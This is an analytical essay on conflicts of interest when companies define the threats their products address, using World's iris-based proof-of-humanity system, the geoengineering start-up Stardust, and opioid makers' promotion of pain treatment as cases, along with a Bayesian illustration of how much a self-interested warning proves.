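# Conflicts of interest when product developers define the threat their products address

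## What the conflict of interest is and how much a self-interested warning proves

A company that sells the remedy for a problem sometimes also tells the public how serious the problem is. Drug makers and computer security firms have long been in this position, and AI companies now are too. The warning may be accurate, and the company may know more about the danger than anyone else. But the company earns more if people believe the warning, so outsiders have to judge how much to trust it.

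World, a recent example, sells proof that an online account belongs to one living human being. It verifies this by photographing the person's iris with a device called the Orb. Sam Altman chairs World's developer, Tools for Humanity, and is also chief executive of OpenAI, whose models help make people easier to imitate. Birchall (2026), in *How to save the internet*, likened this to creating a disease and selling the cure. Nearly 18 million people had enrolled by June 2026. According to Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, the video service Zoom and the investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck were adopting the system in October.

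In Benzinga's *Sam Altman Builds AI Trust Problems and Solutions at Once* (2026), Trevor Traina, the chief business officer of Tools for Humanity, called Altman's two roles "the absolute opposite" of a conflict. He said Altman saw the problem coming and helped to build an answer, an open protocol that any company may use. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told Benzinga that the overlap would make people distrust the solution.

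### What counts as a conflict

Whether Traina is right depends on what "conflict of interest" means. The usual reference is a 2009 study of medicine by a committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies. Its chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines the term as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. Primary interests are the main duties of the job, such as protecting patients' welfare or the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most of them are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the main duty. The committee concentrated on money because it is easier to see and count, not because it considered money more corrupting than the rest.

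This definition requires only a risk, so a conflict exists whether or not anybody gives in to it, and finding one is a judgment about a situation rather than a person. Traina defends Altman's foresight and the design of the protocol. Even if that whole defence is true, the conflict remains, because Altman stands to gain if people come to believe that they cannot tell humans from machines online.

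The committee had already encountered this kind of defence. Some professionals say that money would never sway them, and others ask critics to judge the decision and ignore the finances. The committee answered that outsiders can seldom establish motives, that people can be influenced without knowing it, and that those competent to judge a decision may be able to do so only after the damage is done.

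The National Academies committee recorded objections to all this, including that rules made for a few miscreants burden everyone else, that a financial tie does not prove bias, and that career ambition and attachment to a theory can bend judgement too. The last objection is fair, and it also applies to critics of companies. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication* identifies Matt Moynahan, who wrote that World's system "deserves a hard look", as chief executive of a security company, GetReal Security. He too is an interested party, a person or organisation that gains if others believe a claim. His criticism needs checking for the same reason that World's warning does, and may be just as sound.

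The definition needs adjusting for companies, because a company does not always owe its audience an honest judgement as a doctor owes a patient. A lock maker, for example, has no duty to give an impartial account of burglary, and customers discount its advertisements because they know what advertisements are for. The conflict begins when a company asks people to rely on its account as they would on an expert's, for instance by briefing a legislature, publishing the results of its own safety tests or paying for studies presented as science. The company then takes on a duty to be accurate, and its interest in sales can conflict with that duty.

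Fraud requires a knowing falsehood told for gain, whereas a company with a conflict of interest may say only what is true. Some cases have elements of both. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2009) mentions "seeding trials", which drug companies design to change what the participating doctors prescribe. These trials are advertising presented as research, and they work because the doctors are less skeptical of them than they would be of an advertisement.

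### Four roles in one company

A company can describe a threat, fund research on it, sell the remedy and seek rules to address it. Each activity is fairly ordinary, and many respectable firms do two or three of them.

World and the people around it play some part in all four roles, though their link to the research is the weakest. Nick Pickles, the chief policy officer of Tools for Humanity, described AI-driven bots as an "existential threat to the future of the internet" in a podcast, Bateman and Pickles's *Can This Orb Kill AI Bots?* (2026). On research, TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now* (2025) quoted a paper in which OpenAI staff and researchers from universities and nonprofits warned that AI agents, programs that act online for their users, could overwhelm other online activity. On sales, Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*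 reported a plan to charge apps that verify their users through World, while users pay nothing. On rules, World Foundation (2026), a body that raises money for the project, sent US regulators comments on a proposed rule about how issuers of stablecoins, a type of digital currency, should identify customers. Companies routinely comment on proposed rules, but a rule about identity can create customers by law, and Pickles counts explaining the technology to governments as part of the company's job.

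Outsiders should worry that these roles can remove the checks on one another. Normally, a company that exaggerates a danger encounters someone with no reason to agree, such as a university that measures the danger differently, a rival with a cheaper remedy, or an official who asks whether a rule is needed. If the company also paid for the measurements, they may be affected by sponsor bias, the tendency of research to favour whoever paid for it, which researchers have documented in drug trials. If the official then uses those measurements to write a rule requiring the kind of product the company sells, nobody involved stood to lose by overstating the danger.

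Ignoring everyone with a stake would throw away much of what there is to know. The Institute of Medicine committee made clear that medicine depends heavily on companies, which hold the chemical libraries where researchers look for new drugs, can manufacture a candidate drug in quantity, know the approval process, and can raise the capital to get through it. Academic and industry scientists together developed the successive classes of drugs that turned HIV infection from a fatal illness into a chronic one. Between 1995 and 2003, industry supplied 57 to 61 percent of the money for US biomedical research each year.

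The people and companies with a conflict of interest also tend to know the most about the threat. Pickles worked at Twitter for ten years and watched people find a way round each new defence against fake accounts. A security firm sees attacks that its customers would rather not publicise, and an AI company can test a model months before outsiders have access to it. This is a problem because they also choose how much of what they know to share.

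### Two directions of bias

A company can gain by understating the harm its product does or by overstating the problem its product solves. The second is called threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. Most products raise only one of these concerns. A cigarette company has no reason to exaggerate the risk of lung cancer, and a burglar alarm company does not cause burglaries.

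An AI lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable general AI models, can have reasons both to play down the danger and to play it up, because its product is at once the hazard and the proposed defence. It would like customers to find its current model safe to use. It may also like governments and investors to think that AI is becoming powerful enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands, and that a model from a responsible lab is part of the answer. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* describes both messages in two interviews that Altman gave the same reporter four days apart. In the first, he said that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", and in the second, that there had never been a better time to start a company. The article concludes that neither claim is false and that OpenAI needs people to believe both.

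Altman's two companies show the same split. When TIME asked him in 2025 about the idea that AI would erode trust online, he rejected the framing and said the project was not about avoiding "the bot overrun". He conceded that the spread of AI systems posing as humans could be called a downside of AI, though he would not naturally put it that way. A year later, Pickles said that the internet might "just break". OpenAI wants people to welcome AI agents, and Tools for Humanity sells a way to tell agents from people, so each man's emphasis suited a business, though that may be a coincidence.

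The two biases affect different claims, so they do not cancel out. A lab might understate what its present model gets wrong and overstate what a rival's future model will do, and averaging the two statements would not help a reader judge either one. It is better to consider, for each claim, whether the speaker would rather err by overstating or understating it.

### How far a warning should move a reader

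Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, can quantify how much a warning proves. It needs three inputs: how likely the threat seemed beforehand, how likely the speaker would be to warn if the threat were real, and how likely the speaker would be to warn if it were not.

Take a reader who starts at 10%. A company with a remedy to sell would warn with probability 0.9 if the threat were real and 0.6 if it were not. (These are made-up figures.) Now imagine 1,000 such threats. A hundred are real, and the company warns about 90 of them. Nine hundred are not, and it warns about 540 of those as well. That makes 630 warnings, of which 90 are true, or one in seven:

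P(real | warning) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%

A tester with nothing to sell might also warn with probability 0.9 about a real threat, but with probability only 0.1 about an unreal one. The tester would issue 90 true warnings and 90 false ones, so a warning would raise the reader's estimate that the threat is real from 10% to 50%. Both speakers warn about real threats equally often, so their warnings differ in strength as evidence only because one speaker raises fewer false alarms.

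| Speaker | Warns if real | Warns if not | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a remedy to sell | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 3% |
| Tester with nothing to sell | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 1% |
| Company that pays a price for warning | 0.7 | 0.2 | 28% | 4% |

The company's warning still raises the reader's estimate slightly. If the company were certain to warn whether or not the threat was real, the estimate would stay at 10%. "They would say that, wouldn't they" is therefore a reason to set a warning aside and look for other evidence, but not to think the threat less likely than before. Silence from the eager company is quite informative, because the company passed up a chance to sell.

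Warnings from more companies add less evidence than their number suggests. If five companies each warned independently, with the same 0.9 and 0.6, they would raise the reader's estimate from 10% to 46%. But companies that sell the same kind of product, read the same studies and court the same investors are hardly independent, and the fifth warning may add almost nothing.

The last row of the table is a company that loses money by warning, for example because it must stop selling its own product until someone has dealt with the danger. It will stay silent about some real threats, so its chance of warning about a real one is 0.7. Its chance of warning about an imaginary one falls much further, to 0.2, which makes its warning stronger evidence. This works only if the loss deters false warnings more than true ones. If it merely halved the chance of a warning in both cases, from 0.9 to 0.45 and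 from 0.6 to 0.3, the reader's estimate would be back at 14%.

It is hard to tell whether a warning helps or hurts the person who gives it. An AI chief who calls the technology dangerous may frighten customers and invite regulation, but may also be telling investors how powerful the technology is. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* argues that the AI chiefs were honest when they warned of new risks, and that the public increasingly believes them and is appalled. Public anger certainly hurts the chiefs, but it supports the honesty of their warnings only to the extent that they saw it coming when they spoke.

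A founder's honesty does not settle whether his warning is right. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Altman told his future co-founder Alex Blania he was certain that people would soon be unable to assume that what they read online came from a human. He believed this before there was an Orb to sell, which is some evidence that he was sincere. But a founder who is sure of a danger will warn about it whether or not he is right, so under Bayes' rule his warning is no stronger evidence than that of a cynic who would also warn either way.

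The inputs are mostly guesswork. Estimating the 0.6 requires a record of the company's false alarms, and few companies have warned about enough distinct threats to have one. False alarms are also hard to recognise afterwards, because when nothing terrible happens the seller can credit its product. The starting 10% may come from articles that quote the same companies. "The threat" also usually covers several possibilities that need separate estimates, such as bots that spoil an online poll and bots that make the internet unusable. The arithmetic is more useful for comparing speakers than for producing a reliable probability.

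### Questions to put to a case

A reader can try to find out who gained from a warning, who could check it, and what they found if they did.

It is fairly clear who gains from World. According to TIME, the project reserves a quarter of its cryptocurrency, Worldcoin, for the backers and staff of Tools for Humanity, including Altman and Blania. All the coins together were worth about $12 billion on paper in 2025, though most were not in circulation. PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) reported that World Foundation raised another $52.5 million in July 2026. But Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) described a struggle to win over ordinary users, and by June the company had laid off staff and planned to shrink in most of its markets. One of the October customers, Bain Capital, is also an investor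 in the company, according to Biometric Update.

Who can check a warning depends on what it claims. People who do not sell the Orb have confirmed that machines can pass for humans and do damage. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that AI-written comments on a Reddit forum were up to six times as successful as human ones at changing the minds of users who did not know they were reading AI. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. World cites this case, and Xataka's *La empresa biométrica de Sam Altman hace su primer gran movimiento* retells it. The claim that the internet will break is a forecast that nobody has shown to be true and that no audit of the company could confirm.

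The product is easier to inspect than the forecast. Tiago Sada, the company's chief product officer, told Nusca's newsletter that everything is "open source and auditable". German regulators examined it, found "fundamental data protection issues" and ordered the company to let European users delete even the anonymised codes it derives from their irises. The company appealed, arguing that people who could erase themselves completely could enrol twice, and in 2025 the regulator was reassessing its decision. The product also leaves part of the threat unaddressed. The threat Pickles describes includes floods of machine-written posts and videos, but World ID shows only that a human holds the account, and a verified human can post as much machine-written text as anyone else.

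## Stardust, a company that sells solar geoengineering

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, is developing a response to global warming, which scientists with no commercial interest had established decades before the company existed. According to Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), the United Nations now accepts that holding warming to 1.5°C is out of reach. Stardust itself argues more narrowly that governments may need to reflect sunlight away from the Earth, and that manufactured particles would do this better than the sulphur compounds most researchers have studied. It has also written safety requirements that it thinks any such system should meet.

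Researchers call the technique stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release fine particles roughly 20 km up, where they would scatter a little sunlight back to space, as sulphur from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did. Stardust's white paper on safety, *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026), estimates that reflecting about 1% of sunlight would offset the greenhouse gases that have built up since 1850. Ocean Visions' *State of Approach* explains that the particles can stay up for a year or more before they fall. The aircraft would have to keep flying to maintain the cooling, since the carbon dioxide would still be in the atmosphere. Another Stardust paper, *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the cooling would wear off within one to three years if the flights stopped suddenly.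 The warming it had masked would arrive in that time, which scientists call termination shock. A government that started would therefore find it hard to stop, and could depend on its supplier for decades.

### The company and its only customers

Yanai Yedvab, Amyad Spector and Eli Waxman, three physicists with careers in Israeli state research, founded Stardust in 2023. According to Marcus in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*, they were alarmed that warming was already passing the limits of the Paris Agreement and wanted a technology that would work at once. They raised $15 million at first and another $60 million in October 2025. E&E News' *Betting on climate failure, these investors could earn billions* counted $115.8 million invested in nine start-ups whose technology could limit sunlight, so Stardust had attracted about two thirds of the total. Young (2026) reported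 in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that the company had still raised $75 million as of September 2026.

Stardust's customers have to be governments, because nobody buys planetary cooling privately. *The Strange and Totally Real Plan to Blot Out the Sun* (Mathiesen and Hiar, 2025) described a confidential presentation that Stardust showed investors in 2023. In it, Stardust planned a "gradual temperature reduction demonstration" for 2027, $200 million a year in government contracts by 2030, and full global deployment by 2035, with annual revenue of $1.5 billion. Yedvab, the chief executive, confirmed that the document was genuine and said the company's thinking had since become "a bit more nuanced". An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies said that when policymakers finally respond to the slow energy transition, "you want to own the company that can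 intervene".

Stardust kept the particle secret for its first three years. It asked scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing the technology, which is normal for a start-up with an invention to patent, and Yedvab said most agreed. Daniele Visioni, a climate scientist at Cornell University, spent half a day with the company in 2024, refused to sign, and could not get answers to many of his questions. The agreements weakened outside scrutiny because the people who knew the details had promised not to discuss them.

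Outsiders also learned late about Stardust's outdoor work. The investor presentation included photographs of a light aircraft trailing a white plume over a runway. The company says these flights checked measuring equipment and used commercial materials such as air-show smoke, according to SRM360's *Stardust*, an entry in a tracker of such experiments. The company had also planned to test its particles inside aircraft flying at 18 km, which would draw in outside air and release nothing. According to later reporting, it has no current plans for outdoor tests.

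### The adviser's report

In January 2024 Yedvab asked Janos Pasztor, a former UN climate official, how the company could win public trust. Pasztor had spent years urging governments to write rules for solar geoengineering, and he doubted that a company should develop it for profit. He agreed to work as an independent consultant if Stardust let him publish his report, recorded any disagreements in it, and sent his fee to an organisation of his choice. He chose the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Pasztor's *Governance Recommendations for the For-Profit SAI Startup “Stardust”* gives the fee as $15,000, while Mathiesen and Hiar give it as $27,000.

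These terms were unusually good for a paid review, and the report, published in September 2024, contained advice that the company would find awkward. Pasztor recalled that Stardust accepted nearly all of it in discussion, but the company's later conduct was more mixed.

| Pasztor's advice | What Stardust did |
|---|---|
| Support a moratorium on deployment until more is known about the risks | Did not adopt it. Yedvab said companies should not tell policymakers which mechanisms to use |
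| Publish a voluntary code of conduct | Was still working on it in November 2025, and published guiding principles in April 2026 |
| Name its investors | Had not done so on its website by November 2025 |
| Announce small tests before they happen | Disputed this when Pasztor proposed it |
| Make its intellectual property available to governments, through a buyout or for free | Is seeking patents, and promises a strategy that "will serve the public interest" |

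In SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*, Pasztor welcomed the April principles but wanted to know how Stardust was carrying out each one. He wrote that without such details the exercise was "more PR than real transparency". He had obtained the right to publish his advice but could not make the company follow it.

Stardust's later proposals are also hard to reconcile with Yedvab's reason for rejecting the moratorium, which was that companies should not tell policymakers which mechanisms to adopt. Five months after he said this, Stardust proposed technical requirements for the whole field, and a month later it proposed a technical basis for cooperation between states.

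### Lobbying for oversight

Stardust hired the law firm Holland & Knight in early 2025 to lobby Congress. The law requires firms to disclose such work, but Holland & Knight did so only after journalists asked about it, and it blamed a clerical error. The firm's fees for the year had reached $260,000 by November. Stardust also retained WestExec Advisors, a consultancy founded by veterans of the Obama administration, to help it shape possible US and international rules.

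Yedvab told Hiar and Mathiesen, in *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months* (2025), that Stardust was not asking for money or particular laws. He said it was telling members of Congress about its work and the need for "appropriate and robust oversight", including limits on Stardust itself. He may well mean it, but he also said his investors were betting that regulation would come and that Stardust, as a responsible company, would be best placed to win the contracts that followed. A company with no lawful route to its only customers would ask for rules whether or not it cared about safety, so the request is weak evidence of whether Stardust does.

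### Requirements that suit the product

In April 2026 Stardust published its guiding principles and the white paper on safety, which Hiar (2026) covered in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*. Waxman and colleagues write that setting such requirements is the responsibility of governments, and they offer theirs as a first proposal. Some are quite specific:

- The particles should not react with gases in the stratosphere.
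- They should change the world's average ozone layer by no more than 1 Dobson unit, a measure of ozone thickness that naturally varies by more than 3 from year to year.
- They should warm the lower stratosphere over the tropics by no more than 1.5°C.
- Operators should be able to predict the cooling effect in each region to within 10%.
- Most of the effect should fade within about a year of the last flight.

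Marianna Linz, head of research at Reflective, a nonprofit that supports research on stratospheric aerosols, found many of the requirements reasonable. She also called some of the thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and pointed out a mistake about what controls water vapour in the stratosphere.

A month later Stardust disclosed two particle designs. *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (Spector, Kislev and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, GEN1, as a sphere of amorphous silica, a common food additive. The second, GEN2, is still in development and has a core of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, inside a silica shell. Spector and colleagues judge both designs against the company's own requirements.

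The heating limit is evidence that Stardust did not simply set its requirements to fit its product. Silica absorbs some infrared radiation and warms the air around it, so by Stardust's own account GEN1 cannot reach the full 1% reflection without exceeding the limit. A company that wanted only to pass its own test would have picked a looser limit. But the limit also gives a government a reason to buy GEN2.

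The rule against reactive particles is more convenient for Stardust, which has put much of its effort into low reactivity, the property on which silica does best. In *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection*, Lostier, Segev and colleagues (2026) exposed four minerals to gases found in the stratosphere. Hydrogen chloride matters most of these gases, because reactions on particle surfaces can turn it into forms of chlorine that destroy ozone. At stratospheric concentrations, calcite, a form of calcium carbonate, held the most hydrogen chloride, ten thousand times as much as amorphous silica, which held the least. This gives silica an advantage over the other minerals. But Sandro Vattioni, who studies solid particles at ETH Zurich, said that surface chemistry is not among the most serious drawbacks of sulphuric acid droplets, and that the main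 attraction of alternatives is that they may heat the stratosphere less.

Waxman and colleagues acknowledge that the ozone limit is slightly below the trends that instruments can now detect, and below what current climate models resolve. Stardust deserves some credit for choosing a strict limit, but observers would struggle to prove a breach. A regulator would have to rely heavily on laboratory results and models, which for these particles come mostly from Stardust and its partners.

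The proposed scheme for coordination between states favours the product most clearly. Yahav and colleagues address a real problem, which is that winds mix stratospheric particles within weeks, so nobody could tell which country had released what. They propose that states agree on a permitted amount of cooling, measured from the particle layer itself, and that manufacturers mark every batch with trace elements or isotopes. A second, hidden signature would identify the factory and expose anyone who copied the public label. They compare this with the inspection of civilian nuclear material.

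They also state that both parts "depend on using purpose-built solid particles, not sulfates". In *Reading the Signals*, Thompson (2026) noted that Stardust could supply such particles and is patenting the tagging technique. Michael Thompson is managing director of the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), a nonprofit that campaigns for wider public involvement in decisions about the technology. Under the scheme, inspectors could presume that any material without a registered signature was undeclared. A country that used sulphur, the method with the longest research record, would therefore come under suspicion for its choice of material. The April white paper had described tagging only as "advantageous".

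This preference is partly based on physics. The stratosphere already contains a lot of natural sulphate, which makes a small addition hard to detect, and droplets that form from a gas in the air cannot be marked in a factory. But a lot of money also depends on which material governments choose. A Stardust manufacturing study, whose abstract Geoengineering News (2026) reproduced in *Stardust has disclosed details of the materials*, estimates that the particles would cost about $5 per kilogram and that reflecting 1% of sunlight would require factories able to make 10 million tonnes a year. At that volume, the particles alone would cost about $50 billion a year.

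It is also unclear whether Stardust designed its particle to meet the requirements or wrote the requirements to suit the particle. Stardust says it derived them from first principles. DSG's *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM* objects that the company was developing and testing its technology well before it published any principles. Stardust did the early work in private, so outsiders cannot tell. Shuchi Talati, who founded DSG, says in Hiar's *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (2026) that a company cannot "define safety according to their own standards and then self-certify". AI labs face a similar complaint about the safety frameworks they write for themselves.

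### Who wrote the papers

The coordination paper lists as its authors three people at Stardust and Matthew Waxman, a law professor whose only listed affiliation is Columbia University. A declaration at the end discloses that he consults for the company. Mathiesen and Hiar report that he does this work through WestExec, the firm helping Stardust shape regulation. He has followed the usual disclosure rules, but a reader who sees only the first page would take him for an outside expert.

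The safety white paper has only Stardust authors and thanks 13 outside specialists for comments. The acknowledgement doesn't mention that at least four of them have working ties to the company. David Avnir, Manolis Romanias and Brian Rose co-wrote papers that Stardust released in May, and Ruth Signorell works at ETH Zurich, which has a contract with Stardust to study mineral particles until spring 2027. These ties don't make their comments less competent, but they make the list weaker evidence of independent review than it looks.

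Stardust's critics have interests too. Reflective depends on continued demand for research, and DSG is helping to build the oversight body it recommends. Vattioni specializes in solid particles and works at the university that holds the Stardust contract, so he would have had reason to be kinder to the company than he was.

### The technical objections

In SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* (2026), David Keith of the University of Chicago, who has studied solar geoengineering for decades and refused to advise Stardust, praised the company's work on coatings. But he thinks the direct risks of sulphuric acid are surprisingly small in the early phases of deployment, and he sees no reason to expect lower risks from Stardust's particles. He thinks the particles carry a greater danger of unpleasant surprises, because volcanoes have put sulphur into the stratosphere many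 times and nobody has tested engineered silica there. Horton, Smith and Keith's *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* (2025) had similarly described sulphur as the only option with a clear path to deployment.

Visioni was harsher, accusing the company of overconfidence based on "preliminary, patchy results". He attributed this overconfidence to the need to justify its investors' money. He also said that silica and calcite were both already in the scientific literature, and that their safety is more contested than Stardust suggests. Vattioni found some of the papers novel and of high quality, but thought that others showed gaps in their authors' understanding of basic stratospheric chemistry. He said that it took decades of international research to understand the sulphuric acid that occurs naturally in the stratosphere, and that a new particle would need a comparable effort.

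Ali Akherati, a scientist at Reflective, objected that Stardust's chemistry relies on room-temperature measurements, whereas the stratosphere is far colder and reactions behave differently there. But the abstract of one paper, on the engineered version of the silica particle, reports measurements of four gases at low temperatures relevant to the lower stratosphere. The objection may still apply to the comparison of four minerals, whose abstract mentions no temperature.

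Akherati's other chemical objection, which is harder to answer, is that the particles would collide with natural sulphate droplets in the stratosphere and sulphuric acid would condense on them. Even if the particles were inert in the laboratory, their surface would then be much like that of the sulphate they were supposed to improve on. Stardust knows about this risk. Its white paper requires that any such effect on ozone stay small, and its engineers treat the silica to repel water. Experiments under realistic conditions are needed to show whether the treatment survives a year among acid droplets.

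Fine powders clump together, and clumps reflect less light and fall sooner. In Segev, Levine and colleagues' *Efficient dispersal of submicron solid particles for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026), a water-repellent coating raised the share of powder that came out as particles smaller than a micron from 10% to between 50% and 85%. The method worked best with about ten kilograms of air for each kilogram of powder. At that ratio, an aircraft releasing ten tonnes of powder an hour would need to push a hundred tonnes of air through the equipment each hour. Keith, who called dispersal perhaps the biggest technical barrier to using solid particles, judged the results "a few orders of magnitude" short of practical deployment, and Akherati made the same criticism.

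Spector and colleagues estimate that spreading 10 million tonnes a year would take about 500 aircraft, each able to carry some 20 tonnes above 18.5 km. Douglas MacMartin, an aerospace engineer at Cornell, told Mathiesen and Hiar that no existing aircraft can reach 18 km with a reasonable payload. Yedvab replied that his company's research had found "no showstopper". Manufacturers now make around 100 tonnes of this kind of silica a year, and the full plan would need about 100,000 times as much.

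### Stardust's case

Yedvab's best argument is that somebody has to do this research and public bodies have mostly declined. Parson and Keith (2024) reviewed the field and found that limited funding and poor coordination had left research too small to assess the technique's promise or risks. Harvard University and the University of Washington both started programmes but had to stop outdoor experiments after local opposition. Yedvab says that philanthropy alone could not have paid for work on Stardust's scale. He told Marcus that the worst outcome would be for governments to discover in a decade that they needed the technology and that the work was unfinished. If warming becomes bad enough, some government may try solar geoengineering anyway, and the world would then be better off with tested particles and a way to trace them.

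The company also says that deployment is premature. Yahav and colleagues propose starting with tiny trials, and want governments or international bodies to lead any test large enough to affect the climate. Stardust promises to work only under established governance. Yedvab says the public need not trust the company, because others should test and verify what it makes. In May 2026 Stardust published its designs in enough detail for rivals and critics to examine them. Yvette Ramos and Filipe Duarte Santos of the University of Lisbon called this openness unusual and thought patents were only secondary in the company's approach, but Hiar describes patents as a key component of its business strategy.

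Publication is the strongest of these points, because it exposed the company to the criticism above and lets other laboratories repeat the measurements. Stardust risks less by saying that deployment is premature, since it has nothing ready to deploy. Its more urgent statements are consistent with that one but, unlike it, attract investors. The white paper opens with the claim that reflecting sunlight "may be the only way to limit global warming in the coming decades", and in October 2025 Yedvab said that a staged start was possible before 2030 if a government signed up.

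Stardust had promised to begin publishing findings in peer-reviewed journals in early 2026. In May it released preprints that had not yet been peer reviewed, and said it was submitting them to journals. Its summary already described the first particle as "fully bio-safe". Reviewers can check whether the measurements support that description. They are less well placed to decide whether 1.5°C of heating is acceptable or whether the world should require tagged particles, because those are choices for governments.

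### Who would write the rules instead

The oldest proposal is the Oxford Principles, which a group of British academics drew up in 2009. Under these principles, governments should regulate geoengineering as a public good, the public should take part in decisions, researchers should publish their results openly, impacts should be assessed independently, and governance should be in place before deployment. María Inés Carabajal, an anthropologist at Argentina's national research council, cited the principles in criticizing Stardust. She called its pursuit of patents without full disclosure or independent assessment "deeply problematic". Under the American Geophysical Union's ethical framework, which Visioni helped to write, researchers should be open about their funding, aims and plans from the start, so that nobody can hide a negative result. Stardust now meets part of this standard, but it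 met little of it during its first three years.

No one enforces either document. Four nonprofits (DSG, the American Geophysical Union, the Natural Resources Defense Council and India's Council on Energy, Environment and Water) are building the Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform so that such principles are applied consistently. The platform would be independent of the companies and laboratories it oversees, which would remove the main defect of Stardust's self-written rules. Participation would be voluntary, so the platform could embarrass a company that stayed away but could not stop it. Legal Planet's *Should Private Firms Be Involved in Cooling the Planet* (2025) points instead to drug approval, where clinical trials are tightly regulated because the developer profits from a good result.

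Others want public funding for the research. Quentin Scott of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network says private companies have been able to shape the field because the US government failed to invest in it, and Craig Segall of Climate Hub wants public research and public oversight to grow together. Public laboratories could repeat Stardust's measurements and compare silica with sulphur without a stake in which material did better. They would still have interests, such as keeping their grants, but they would not need a government to start spraying in order to pay back investors.

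The campaign for a non-use agreement rejects that approach. Almost 600 academics had signed its 2022 call, which asks governments to stop funding the research, refuse patents and rule out deployment. In *Solar geoengineering for profit*, Bruggink, Low and colleagues ask why supporters of geoengineering research were surprised when a company tried to make money from it. A full agreement would destroy Stardust's market, but a partial one could help the company. If governments cut research funds without banning private work, even fewer public scientists would be able to contradict Stardust.

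Governments have adopted neither course. A Swiss proposal for a UN expert group on the risks and opportunities of solar geoengineering failed in 2024, for the second time. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day, closed-door summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap found the field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

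## Drug companies and the diseases their products treat

Stardust has yet to sell anything, so nobody can compare its warnings with its product's effects. Drug companies have publicised the conditions their products treat for more than a century, and lawsuits have made public some of their internal files. The record on makers of opioid painkillers is one of the fullest. These companies were right that doctors left a lot of pain untreated, but they misled doctors about how safe their drugs were.

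### Opioid makers and untreated pain

In the early 1990s many doctors feared addiction so much that they held back morphine even from dying patients. Charles Cleeland and colleagues surveyed American outpatients with advanced cancer in 1994 and found that 42% of those in pain were getting too little medicine for it.

Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, in 1996. Cancer patients were a small market, and Purdue also wanted doctors to prescribe the drug for back pain, arthritis and other chronic pain. It paid for more than 20,000 educational programmes about pain between 1996 and 2002, according to the US Government Accountability Office, and helped to fund teaching materials from the body that accredits American hospitals. The American Pain Society, which took money from Purdue and other manufacturers, urged doctors to treat pain as the "fifth vital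 sign" and measure it as routinely as pulse and temperature. Much of this material did not mention OxyContin, but Purdue could still benefit because a company with a leading product gains when the whole market grows. OxyContin prescriptions for non-cancer pain rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002.

Doctors still worried about addiction, and Purdue's sales representatives told them that the risk was below 1%. The usual source for this claim was a five-sentence letter published in a medical journal in 1980. The letter reported four new cases of addiction among 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one dose of an opioid. It provided no evidence about people who would take the drug at home for years. In 2017, Pamela Leung and colleagues examined 608 later citations of the letter and found that 72% used it as evidence that addiction was rare and 81% did not mention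 that the patients were in hospital. A 2015 review of patients with chronic pain put the rate of addiction at 8% to 12%.

David Weissman and David Haddox, later an executive at Purdue, coined the word "pseudoaddiction" in 1989 in a report on a single patient, a 17-year-old with leukaemia whose demands for medicine looked like addiction. They concluded that his doctors were giving him too little. They may well have been right, and this surely happens to other patients. But opioid makers and the groups they funded extended the idea to people with chronic pain in general. They advised doctors to consider that the dose might be too low if a patient asked for a drug by name or ran out of pills early.

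Doctors have no good way to tell pseudoaddiction from addiction. Patients in pain and patients with an addiction both ask for more of the drug. The proposed test was to raise the dose and see whether this behaviour stopped, but a higher dose will stop it for a while in both groups. A doctor who accepted the idea of pseudoaddiction would therefore treat the main warning sign of harm as a reason to prescribe more of the drug causing the harm.

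Marion Greene and Andrew Chambers searched the medical literature in 2015 and found 224 articles that discussed pseudoaddiction. None had tested whether it existed. Eighteen went beyond a mention and argued about the concept, and all four of those that acknowledged drug company funding supported it. Endo, another opioid maker, had trained its sales staff in the idea. One of its vice presidents told New York's attorney general that he knew of no research validating it.

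### Payments to patient groups

In February 2018 Senator Claire McCaskill, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's homeland security committee, published an investigation of payments by five opioid makers to 14 patient groups and medical societies. Gant News' *Senate report says patient advocacy groups get kickbacks from opioid manufacturers* (2018) puts the total at almost $9 million over five years, including just over $4.1 million from Purdue. The makers paid about another $1.6 million to doctors affiliated with the groups. Purdue acknowledged its donations and said its support for outside organisations included annual dues. The day before the report came out, Purdue had announced that its representatives would stop promoting opioids to doctors.

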